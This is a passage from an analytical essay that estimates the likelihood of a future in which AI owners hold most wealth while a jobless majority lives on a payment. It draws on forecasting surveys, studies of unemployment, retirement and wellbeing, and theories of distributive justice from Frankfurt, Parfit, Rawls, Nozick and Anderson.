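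Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow. The 14% is the probability that the rapid description will be the best match of the three, which doesn't require everything in it to come true.

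| United States, economists' median forecasts | Latest figure | 2050, overall | 2050, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Economic growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

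Even the last column is much milder than the constrained-majority scenario. More than half of adults still work or want to, and the typical household is richer than today. The richest 10% last held 80% of American wealth in the late 1930s, and they are roughly 13 million households, too many to call a small group of owners. Growth of 3.5% a year would make the economy about 2.3 times as large by 2050. A 5% share of that, divided equally, would lift a family of four above the poverty guideline, but a person living alone would reach it only if the economy grew to 3.5 times its current size.

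Other groups gave somewhat different answers for the rapid case. Superforecasters expected the richest 10% to hold only 75% of wealth. The AI experts expected faster growth than the economists, at 5.3% a year, but a lower labour share (40%) and a lower median income ($95,000). The AI experts' forecast is closer to the constrained-majority scenario because it combines higher output with a lower income for the typical household, but it is still far from that scenario.

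The medians also leave out some extreme possibilities. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full range of predictions for the rapid case and found a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 2%. Slower progress could also push participation that low by 2050, but an economist with these views would put the first figure in the chain much nearer 0.05 than 0.5, which would bring the total below 1%.

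The economists may be too cautious. They forecast only 6% unemployment in 2050 even in their rapid scenario, where machines can do most jobs in 2030. Many of them expect adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers, or expect energy, chips and construction to hold growth back. The weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe would have a similar effect. These reasons are serious, but they are based on technologies that needed people to install and run them. If AI can do that work too, the comparison with electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

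Economists in the survey thought there was less than a 1% chance that the United States would adopt a universal basic income (UBI) by the end of 2026, and only 37% supported the version they were shown, which would pay each adult $1,000 a month. But many respondents expected rapid AI progress to make such policies more likely, and some thought it would make a UBI inevitable.

### What AI risk experts fear

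*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 AI experts answered the same questions over three rounds in late 2025 and saw each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. One of the 24 risks was "power centralization", meaning that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or have access to it. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from this by 2030 at 18% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 11% with practical, affordable countermeasures. With countermeasures, they also put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment at 11%.

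None of these figures can go into the chain. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage such as a global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US output, so a fairly modest shock would count. A constrained-majority world where everyone lived comfortably might not count, unless an expert thought the loss of political power was bad enough. The figures also include coups and stop at 2030, before most versions of the scenario would begin.

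The study is better evidence about how hard the problem is to fix. Almost a quarter of the experts put power centralization among their three greatest concerns, more than chose any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. This supports a fairly high probability of concentrated ownership, at least under the modest policies the experts had in mind.

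### AI has sped up since these surveys

Both surveys collected their answers before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individual forecasters and finds that nearly all who changed their predicted dates for AGI during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

A larger panel still expects a long wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The panel's definition covers only work that is mainly non-physical, so the chance of nearly full automation by then should be lower. But on one measure, progress has been faster than the panel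 forecast. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours, succeeding 80% of the time. Anthropic's Mythos had reached just over three hours by 8 May.

In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. That is a reason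 to take fast progress seriously, but also not to rely too much on their new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Faster progress raises the first figure in the chain. If that figure goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the total rises from 7% to about 12%. But other figures should change too. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, so people would be more likely to lose control. Lowering the probability that people keep control to 0.6 brings the total down to 9%. Very fast progress might also move the world through the constrained-majority stage in less than a generation. If the last figure drops to 0.3 as a result, the total is 5%, below the original 7%. So the news of 2026 makes the scenario more urgent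 to think about, because it could begin much sooner, but doesn't clearly make it more likely.

A deliberate slowdown, by contrast, would make automation by 2050 less likely but give people a better chance of staying in control when it came. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop, and thinks a good one could gain 20 to 50 years.

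### The default outcome or a narrow band

According to Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Laine believes that lasting wealth inequality is the likely result if humanity survives the transition. Alexander's own image of a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty suggests that this outcome is unlikely. They differ partly because Laine assumes the first two conditions in the chain, that automation arrives and that it does so under human control. If he gave each of the other three conditions a probability of 0.8, the scenario would have a 51% chance once the first two were met, making it slightly more likely than not. Including the chain's figures for the first two lowers its overall chance to 20%.

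In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. He means this as a sceptical figure, but 20% is not negligible. He argues that an underclass would exist only between the time people lose their jobs to AI and the time AI either kills everyone or makes nearly everything plentiful, and he expects that period to be shorter than a generation. But he also gives a 25% chance that AI able to pack a century of technological progress into a year arrives more than 50 years after AGI, which leaves room for a longer period.

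His 20% also includes underclasses without a decent floor, so the figure for the constrained-majority scenario should be lower. However, he gives a 20% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people in it but not to us, for example because very effective entertainment keeps them happy while they lose important parts of human life. If a few owners ran such a world, it would fit the constrained-majority scenario, so some of what Alexander counts as plenty may belong there.

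*Against the permanent underclass* gives a different reason to expect the scenario to be short-lived. It predicts that returns on capital will rise sharply and that a large, unhappy underclass will probably exist for a time, but doubts that the capitalists could become a permanent ruling elite. This is a better argument against centuries of rule by the same owners than against a few decades of it, since Oman's sultan kept his position for half a century with far weaker technology.

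The evidence supports a probability between 1% and 20%, with the low end for people who share the economists' view of automation. A much higher estimate would need strong evidence that the arrangement would last, and the evidence is weakest on that point.

### Common errors

- Comparing numbers that answer different questions. The economists' 14%, the risk experts' 18% and Alexander's 20% look as if they agree. The first is about what AI can do in 2030, the second about catastrophic harm by 2030 and the third about an underclass that lasts more than a generation.

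- Adding conditions until the answer is small. Ten conditions at 0.8 each give 11%, however likely the outcome really is. A good check is to work out the rival outcomes in the same way and see whether everything adds up to 100%.

- Mistaking a correlation for the effect of a policy. Norway was well governed before it had an oil fund, so a similar fund might achieve less elsewhere.

- Letting an AI system fill in the chain without checking its answers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, and four of the five figures in the chain are conditional.

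### Indicators to watch

Forecasts of the 2050s will be hard to check for decades, but signs of some of the conditions should appear sooner. The first two rows of this table include the economists' median forecasts for 2030. The last two rows use figures from earlier sections, for which the survey doesn't include forecasts.

| Indicator, United States | Latest reading | 2030, overall | 2030, with rapid AI progress |
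|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 55.5% (2025) | 54.3% | 52% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% (2023) | 73.2% | 75% |
| Government revenue from taxes on employment | just over 67% (2024) | no forecast | no forecast |
| Corporate capital held by private firms | about 19% (2025) | no forecast | no forecast |

A labour share of 52% by 2030 would be a warning, while 54% would only continue the present trend. Statisticians measure the labour share in several ways, so readings are comparable only within the same series. The 58.4% that Autor and Kausik cite for 2019 may come from a different series than the 55.5% used here.

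Wealth figures are published late, and small changes in them are weak evidence. The richest 10% already held 73.2% of wealth in 2013 and 2014, so a return to that level would not show that AI was concentrating wealth. A rise to 75% would be higher than any level since the 1980s. A rise in the share of the richest 1% or 0.1% would be better evidence that wealth was concentrating in a small group of owners, especially if the top 10%'s share stayed the same.

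The share of tax revenue that comes from work can mislead unless total revenue is reported too. Suppose the government collects 100, with 67 from work and 33 from everything else. If it shifts taxes towards capital and collects 50 from each, the share from work falls to 50%, and the money for a floor is still there. If wages collapse and taxes on work bring in only 33, the share also falls to 50%, but total revenue drops by about a third, to 66.

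Access to private shares is the hardest of the four indicators to interpret. The 19% figure dates from before SpaceX and Anthropic went public, and those listings should bring it down. But companies can list late, as Anthropic did, so it is better to track how much of a company's growth happens before ordinary people can buy in. If the next big AI and robotics companies list while they are still small, access is widening.

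## Judge how people would fare in such lives

Nobody has lived in a society where most people have a secure income, little paid work and little chance of moving up. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who lost their jobs, retired, or received money without working for it, and from research on having less than others. In most of these studies, people rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. Some also record how people feel during the day, and the two measures can give opposite results.

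### Losing a job

Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used yearly surveys of West German men, initially about 4,200, from 1984 to 1989. Men who became unemployed rated their lives 1.19 points lower than a year earlier, and their ratings did not recover if they stayed unemployed for a second year. Men who found work again gained 1.12 points. These figures compare each man with himself, so the drop isn't just because gloomy people lose their jobs more often. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, combined 29 studies that followed people over time and found that unemployment lowers wellbeing, but also that low wellbeing leads to unemployment.

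A guaranteed income would replace the lost money but not the job, so it matters how much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann, in *Unemployment*, estimate that 85 to 93% of the harm is unrelated to money. *Happiness, Work, and Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2021) cites an estimate that also accounts for the income people expect to lose later. By that estimate, the non-financial harm of unemployment is as large as the harm of losing 80% of former income for men and 55% for women. A man whose $40,000 wage the state replaced in full would therefore need roughly another $32,000 a year to be as satisfied as before.

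These estimates may understate the value of a secure income floor, because unemployed people also worry about whether their money will last. *Job Loss or Income Loss* finds that controlling for financial strain as well as income considerably reduces the estimated harm of unemployment for native-born men, but not for immigrant men. A payment that people trusted could remove that strain.

Unemployed people's days are also better than their answers about life as a whole suggest. Hetschko and colleagues describe a survey in which more than 1,000 Germans reconstructed the previous day hour by hour and rated their feelings.

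| | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant feelings (−10 to 10) | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Share of time when the strongest feeling was unpleasant | 14% | 15% |

The unemployed felt somewhat worse than workers when doing the same things, but they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Work was among the least enjoyable activities. In British data, the unemployed had better days than workers on average, but one American study found them sadder.

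The psychologist Marie Jahoda, who studied an Austrian town after its textile factory closed in the 1930s, thought a job provides five things besides pay: structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. If unemployed people mainly missed structure, contact or activity, they should feel worse during the day. Most studies don't find this, so Hetschko and colleagues think the main losses are status and identity. They concede that worry about future income could produce the same pattern.

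All these people lost their jobs in a society where most others had jobs. Many were also looking for work and could not find it, whereas nobody in the constrained-majority scenario would have to find work to live.

### Money without work

Lotteries help show how a lot of extra money affects people, because luck alone decides who wins. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That is about 0.07 points on the ten-point scale if Swedes' answers vary as much as Germans' do. The gain showed no sign of fading, but the effects on happiness and mental health were too small to distinguish from zero.

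At that rate, offsetting the 1.19 points that West German men lost with their jobs would take about $1.8 million. The comparison is rough, since it combines data from two countries and assumes that every extra dollar helps equally. Some of the prizes closely resembled a basic income, paying $1,400 to $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years. But winners could keep their jobs, and they became richer than the people around them. A payment to everybody would not give recipients that relative advantage, so it might raise satisfaction less.

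Cash trials give smaller sums to people who need them more. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, report on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50. The larger payment greatly reduced stress and improved access to food, but only for a short time. According to Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), mental health was no better after the first year, though recipients had more freedom to pursue their own goals. In a German trial that paid just over 100 people €1,200 a month for three years, recipients worked about as much as the comparison group and reported better mental health and higher life satisfaction.

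In both trials, people knew the money would stop after three years, and most of the people around them had jobs. The trials are therefore better evidence about a temporary supplement to wages than about living on a payment for life.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of work from that of pay by randomly dividing 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. One group got a job recording what their neighbours were doing, for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for two months. The second got the same money for answering surveys, and the third got a small fee. The job raised an index of psychological wellbeing by 0.21, while the money alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. Afterwards, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and most of those would give up about $2.50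 to do it, which was as much as the average refugee had saved.

The job seems to have helped mainly by making people feel more valuable to their families, even though the second group brought home just as much money. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that company or serving the community made the difference. They also warn against applying the result elsewhere. The refugees had no legal right to work, spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or the like, and mostly showed signs of depression. A family with a good flat and the freedom to travel would have much more to do. Still, seven and a half hours of work a week had a clear effect, so a little useful work, like looking after elderly neighbours, might prevent much of the harm.

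### Retirement

When a long-term unemployed person retires, little changes except what other people expect of them. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used German surveys to follow 696 such people. Their life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 in the year they retired, while that of about 2,100 people who retired from jobs stayed at 7.2. The gap between the groups shrank by a third, from 1.05 points to 0.69. The gain was clear for men but not for women. The formerly unemployed also had lower incomes and worse health, which explains some of the remaining gap.

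On average, people who retired from jobs did not become less satisfied. This is the best evidence that a life without work can go well if nobody thinks you should be working. But this seems to depend on having a choice. Hetschko and colleagues' 2021 review cites a loss of about half a point in satisfaction among people who retired but still hoped to work again.

Retirement may also reduce people's sense of purpose. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that the fully retired felt less purpose than people who were working or partly retired, two groups that did not differ. Poor health could explain some of the gap, because it pushes people out of work and may also leave them with less to aim for. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*, point out that not everyone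 loses purpose on retiring and that some people don't think they need a purpose in retirement.

Retirees can look back on decades of work and often feel that they have earned their pensions, and few of them expect a promotion. We therefore can't learn much from the retirement studies about a 25-year-old who has never had a job and probably never will.

### Having less than others

People compare themselves with those around them. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), the economist Erzo Luttmer compared Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income, and the effect was stronger for people who socialised with their neighbours.

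If happiness depended only on how people's incomes compared with others', raising everyone's income equally would make nobody happier. But in this scenario, most people would also be more equal to their neighbours, because nearly everyone nearby would live on the same payment. The effect of the gap between them and the owners would then depend on whether they compared themselves with their neighbours or with the owners they saw on screen.

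Rank may affect health as well as mood. The Whitehall study, led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, followed more than 17,000 male civil servants in London, none of them destitute. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of men in the highest. Smoking and other known risks explained only part of the difference. Later critics argued that healthier children grow up to reach higher grades, which would make rank partly a result of good health. Low-ranking office workers also have to take orders all day. People without jobs would not, although they would depend on whoever controlled their payment.

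Researchers also disagree about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year, while their satisfaction with life continued to rise. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then analysed the data with Barbara Mellers and reported in 2023 that happiness keeps rising for most people, but levels off at around $100,000 for the least happy fifth.

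In this research, happiness rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, so going from $45,000 to $90,000 adds about as much as going from $45 million to $90 million. An owner with a thousand times the majority's income is only ten doublings ahead, so most of the possible gain comes from raising the lowest incomes. But these studies compare richer people with poorer ones, and higher incomes often come with things the payment would not provide. Killingsworth's respondents all had jobs, and much of the link between income and happiness in his data went along with feeling in control of life.

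Sommet and co-authors combined 168 studies comparing more and less equal places, covering more than 11 million people in 38,335 areas (Free Market Alternative, *Individuals in more unequal areas do not report lower subjective well-being*, 2025). They found no overall effect of inequality on wellbeing or mental health. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*, inequality was associated with worse mental health only in low-income samples, and with lower wellbeing where inflation was high. The inflation result would fit a world where land and energy prices reduce what the payment can buy.

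The null result deserves some caution because 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health* cites an earlier analysis in which the risk of depression was 19% higher in more unequal populations. People's perceptions of inequality may also matter more than its actual level. *Mind the gap* (2025) finds that across 71 countries, perceived inequality predicts wellbeing better than measured inequality, though unhappy people may notice inequality more.

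None of this research covers inequality as extreme as Trammell and Patel expect, because no country on record has come close to it. Today's unequal societies also offer some hope of moving up. The economist Albert Hirschman compared people in a growing economy to drivers stuck in a tunnel. When the next lane starts to move, they are pleased at first because they expect to move soon too, but they become furious if they never do. If he was right, people might tolerate inequality less well in a society where they have no hope of moving up.

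### If hardly anyone had a job

Unemployed people seem to suffer less in areas where unemployment is high, according to studies from several countries cited by Hetschko and colleagues. In Switzerland, the gap in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was smaller where fewer voters had backed cuts to unemployment benefits, a sign of weaker expectations that everyone should work. The West German men who left the labour force lost only 0.40 points of life satisfaction, a third as much as those who became unemployed. These findings suggest that shame causes part of the harm, and people would have little reason to feel it in a society where machines did most of the work.

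Friends might also help more in such a society. One study in the 2021 review found that people with stronger social ties lost just as much satisfaction when they became unemployed as people with weaker ties. This may be because friends with jobs remind a jobless person of what is missing, which friends without jobs would not do.

Other evidence suggests that shame is only part of the problem. In a British study of 10,702 people over 17 years, described by What Works Wellbeing, unemployment did less harm to mental health where local unemployment was high, but unemployed people still had worse mental health than people in secure jobs. *Unemployment and health* (2023), which combines many studies, even finds that unemployment damages health more as the unemployment rate rises. That may be because jobs are harder to find, which would matter less to people who didn't need one.

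*The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans, half of whom had been unemployed by the age of 23. Although unemployment was common in this group, those who had never been unemployed were more satisfied with their lives in all 16 surveys up to 2016. Only 11% of the Rohingya refugees had worked in the previous month, yet a job helped them too. Both groups may have kept the expectations of a society where people worked. IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness* sees little scope for governments to change such expectations, but automating most jobs would put far more pressure on those expectations than any policy has.

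### Adaptation or lasting harm

On the optimistic view, people would adapt. Unemployed people feel about as good during the day as workers do, and a third of the gap in life satisfaction disappears when they can call themselves retired. Homemakers gain little satisfaction on retiring, probably because they never judged themselves by whether they had a paid job. Children who grew up without expecting a paid job might judge themselves by friendships, sport, faith or raising a family. They would also have better medicine and more free time than almost anyone today, so their lives could be better than most lives now.

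On the pessimistic reading, people need to be useful, and a payment can't make them useful. Retired people can be useful by volunteering and looking after grandchildren, but if an AI did these things better, their help could feel like a hobby. People who wanted to improve their position could no longer do so in the usual ways. Their unhappiness might last and pass to their children, who would see no reason to study or make plans. Cheap entertainment could keep their days pleasant without making them think their lives were going well.

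The two readings make different predictions:

| | People adapt | The harm lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their jobs | Satisfaction falls, then recovers as joblessness becomes normal | Satisfaction stays low |
| Children born after the transition | About as satisfied as workers today, or more | No more satisfied than their jobless parents |
| Useful part-time work on top of the payment | Adds little once few people have jobs | Adds a clear and lasting benefit |
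| Rising living standards without advancement | People are content | People become frustrated or give up |

The evidence suggests that people's daily mood would adapt. The first generation's life satisfaction seems less likely to recover, because people who built their identity around a job would lose it in middle age, and unemployed people's life satisfaction today doesn't recover while they remain out of work. The first generation should still lose less satisfaction than today's unemployed, who also face money worries and stigma. There is hardly any direct evidence about people born later, who would make up a growing part of the majority.

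A better trial would pay everyone in some towns a decent income for life and offer useful part-time work in half of those towns, chosen at random. Paying whole towns would show what happens when joblessness becomes normal, which trials can't show by paying scattered individuals. If people who were offered work were still more satisfied than the others after ten years, that would support the pessimistic reading. Researchers could also compare people who were 15 when most local jobs disappeared with people who were 45. If people adapt to life without jobs, the younger group should do much better.

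Satisfaction scores alone could mislead, because people who have given up hope may lower their standards and report that they are content. Trials should also record depression, sense of purpose and what people do with their time. Hussam and colleagues' offer of unpaid work is a useful model because it measures how much people want to work by what they are willing to give up for it.

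## Judge whether the distribution is just

People can be content with an arrangement that is unjust to them, so high life satisfaction would not show whether the majority gets what it is owed. Some philosophers judge this by how much people have. Others consider how the fortunes arose, or who has power over whom.

### One hundred people

A, B and C are three possible distributions of yearly income in a society of 100 people. In A, 99 people receive $45,000 each and one owner receives $5 million. In B everyone receives $40,000, and in C everyone receives $90,000. The $45,000 matches the payment per person that 5% of American output would fund after tenfold growth.

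| Test | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,455 | 4,000 | 9,000 | A, then C, then B |
| Sum of logarithms | 385 | 369 | 450 | C, then A, then B |
| Income of the worst off | 45 | 40 | 90 | C, then A, then B |
| People below a line of 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal |
| Gini coefficient | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | B and C equal, then A |

The sum of the logarithms of people's incomes is a common proxy for total wellbeing. It counts each doubling of income as an equal benefit, which roughly matches research on happiness. Moving from A to C doubles the incomes of 99 people and halves the owner's almost six times, so C scores far higher even though it contains less money.

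A looks good compared with B, because everyone is richer in A. Compared with C, A leaves 99 people with half of what they could have had so that one person can be very rich. Defenders of the constrained-majority scenario usually compare it with today, and critics compare it with a world that shares the gains. We need to know what else was achievable to judge whether people have got their due, because the comparison with today only shows whether they have gained.

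C may not be achievable. If A's income could be shared equally without losing any of it, everyone would have 94.55, so C allows for a loss of about 5%. The 99 would still be better off than in A as long as sharing destroyed less than 52% of the total. The 4% capital tax in the earlier example exceeded that limit, leaving a fast-growing economy 56% smaller after 20 years, so a badly designed attempt to reach C could end up near B. A public fund that reinvests much of its income would shrink the economy less, because it changes who owns the machines without reducing their number as much.

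### Enough for everyone

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that once they do, it doesn't matter morally if some have more. Insisting on equality can even cause deaths. If ten patients each need five doses of a drug to survive and there are only 40 doses, all ten will die if each gets four, but eight can be saved if they get five each. Frankfurt still held this view in 2015, when he wrote that inequality "is not in itself objectionable" (quoted in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*).

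Sufficientarianism judges the constrained-majority scenario more favorably than any other theory that looks at how much people have, because everybody in the scenario lives adequately by definition. The philosopher Paula Casal separates its positive thesis, that it is important for people to live above some threshold, from its negative thesis, that other principles of distribution, such as equality, don't matter. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement those principles but cannot replace them. In *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024), Casal writes that the two theses together face "decisive objections" when applied within a single generation.

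The table illustrates one such objection. With the line at 40, someone who accepts both theses has no reason to prefer C to A, although 99 people would have twice as much in C. The verdict also depends heavily on where the line is. If it is set at the British budget for a single adult, about $42,500, everyone in B is below it and nobody in A is. If it is set at 50, 99 people in A are below it.

Some believers in sufficiency hold weaker views. Casal describes one version in which the reasons to benefit people weaken abruptly at the threshold but don't disappear. *Why not More Equality?* associates another, by the philosopher Liam Shields, with agnosticism about inequality above the threshold rather than indifference to it. These versions are easier to believe, but they give the owners a weaker defense. If an extra dollar still matters above the threshold, a decent floor doesn't excuse A when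 C was possible.

### Priority and levelling down

Suppose a disaster wipes out most of the owner's income in A and leaves all 100 people with 45. Nobody gains, yet anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that the disaster made the world better in one way. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection in a 1991 lecture published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995).

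Most egalitarians reply that they also care how well off people are, so they can regret the disaster overall. But Parfit's objection is that nothing about the disaster is good. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than one where only some are, though he would never blind anybody to achieve this. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that egalitarians can resist the objection. Parfit (2012) answers that a theory can be right about which outcome is better overall and still be wrong about which facts make it better.

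Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compares poverty to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Likewise, the position of the worse off is bad because "they are worse off than they might have been", whether or not anyone else is rich. On this view, the owner's 5,000 matters only because some of it could have gone to the other 99.

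The Priority View ranks the three societies in the same order as the sum of logarithms, but for a different reason. The logarithm reflects how much less an extra dollar does for a rich person. Parfit adds that an equally large improvement in someone's life matters less if that life is already going well. His principle also applies across countries. A family in India with $1,400 per person has a stronger claim on the owner than the 99 do, so a payment that satisfies one country's majority might still be the wrong use of the money.

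### Rawls and the owners' incentives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. He thought they would want to protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, so they would accept inequalities of income and wealth only if these made the worst-off group as well off as possible. He called this rule the difference principle. It favours A over B and C over A. Someone who defends A against C has to show that the 99 could not have had more than 45 if the owner had less than 5,000.

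The earlier growth example gives a rough test. A payment of 5% of output that comes entirely out of investment lowers growth from 18% to 16.2% a year. A payment of 10% lowers it to 14.4%, but starts out twice as large and stays larger for about 44 years. Anyone middle-aged at the transition would do better with the 10% payment, though later generations might not. Owners could also pay the extra 5% out of what they consume, in which case it would not lower growth.

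Owners may reply that they would invest less if the government taxed them more. The philosopher G. A. Cohen proposed a test for such replies, which Anderson describes in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). A reason for a policy must justify it no matter which participant in the economy gives the reason to which other. Suppose the owner tells the family in the flat that higher taxes would make them poorer because he would invest less. That may well be true, but only because he would choose to do so. A government might have to give in to him, as it might to a kidnapper, without thinking the result was fair.

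Rawls also put two requirements ahead of the difference principle. Citizens need equal basic liberties, including a fair chance to influence politics whatever their wealth, and people with the same talent and motivation need similar chances of reaching desirable positions. The daughter with a business idea and very little computing power does not have chances similar to those of an owner's child. In later work, Rawls rejected capitalism with a generous welfare state because it lets a small class control the economy and much of politics. He preferred what he called, following Meade, a "property-owning democracy", in which capital is widely held from the start. Rawls would therefore object to a constrained-majority world even if the payment were as large as possible.

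Elizabeth Anderson finds the difference principle too demanding because it gives absolute priority to the worst off, and so could require large sacrifices from people just above them for tiny gains at the bottom. That is a reasonable worry about policies that would hurt the lower middle class, but it hardly applies to A, where the only person above the bottom has 111 times as much as everyone else.

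### Who is entitled to the fortune

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to what they fairly took from nature, what others freely gave or sold them, and what they received as compensation for a wrong. He therefore denied that anyone can judge a society from a table of incomes, which doesn't show how people got their money. He also thought that asking for the best distribution wrongly assumes that there is something to distribute, when most goods already belong to particular people.

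Nozick's best-known example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay 25 cents to watch him, and he ends up with $250,000. They chose to pay, so nobody can complain that he is rich. If 100 million people choose to pay $20 a month for an AI assistant, the company's owner can make the same argument. For Nozick, A would be just if it came about this way, and taxing the owner to reach C would be unjust. C would also be just if the owner gave the money away.

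AI complicates this because the systems learn from text, code and pictures that very many people made. Nozick's theory gives those people a weaker claim than they might expect, because learning from a book doesn't use it up, and an author who gave it away still has everything she had before. Nozick did limit what people may take from nature. He adapted a condition from John Locke, that taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had remained unowned. But he compared people's position with life without private property, a very low standard that a future with excellent medicine for the majority would easily meet. People who lose their wages because customers prefer machines would also have no complaint under his theory, since they never owned their customers' money.

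Several parts of the theory do count against AI fortunes, however:

- A developer that copied work which its makers had a right to withhold owes them compensation.
- Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what they like. An owner who bought up so much land and energy that others could not heat their homes would be in a similar position.
- Nozick thought a patent should last about as long as other people would have needed to make the invention themselves. Rival AI developers are often only months apart, so exclusive rights to the software would be short. This would not affect ownership of chips and power stations.
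- In *The Examined Life* (1989), he proposed that people should not be able to bequeath what they had themselves inherited. Fortunes would then pass to the founders' children and no further.

Parfit questions the entitlements themselves. He imagines food falling from the sky, like the biblical manna, with more landing on some people than on others. The food isn't yours just because it fell on you. He then adds human effort step by step, first equal work on unequal soil, then unequal talent, then unequal effort, and asks at which point the resulting inequality becomes justified. Automation moves owners back towards the start of this series. A founder who spent twenty years building a company can point to talent and effort, but an heir whose machines design and build more machines does little more than collect what they produce.

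Parfit argues that if luck explains an advantage, its holder cannot object on principle to redistribution. Critics of AI fortunes often miss his further point that this doesn't show who should receive the money. A utilitarian would send it wherever it did the most good, and an egalitarian would divide it equally.

Anderson argues for dividing output among those who took part in producing it. She sees the economy as a system of joint production, in which everyone's productivity depends on what others do. Crediting a piece of output to one person therefore makes "an arbitrary cut in the causal web". A chip designer, for example, had teachers, and other people grew her food and drove her to work. On this view, the people whose writing trained an AI system share in producing what it makes, and so do the people whose work supported those writers.

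Anderson, however, had an economy of workers in mind. She expects most people who can work to earn their living when jobs are available, and she denies that citizens owe each other the freedom to live as beach bums. Parfit points out that on some theories of cooperation, people who cannot contribute have no claim. Those theories would exclude most of the population after full automation, which is hard to accept when the owners' machines left them with nothing to contribute. The first generation could still base a claim on its past work and the knowledge it helped to create. Its grandchildren would need a different argument, perhaps that they inherit a share in that knowledge just as the owners' grandchildren inherit shares in the companies.

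### A limit on wealth

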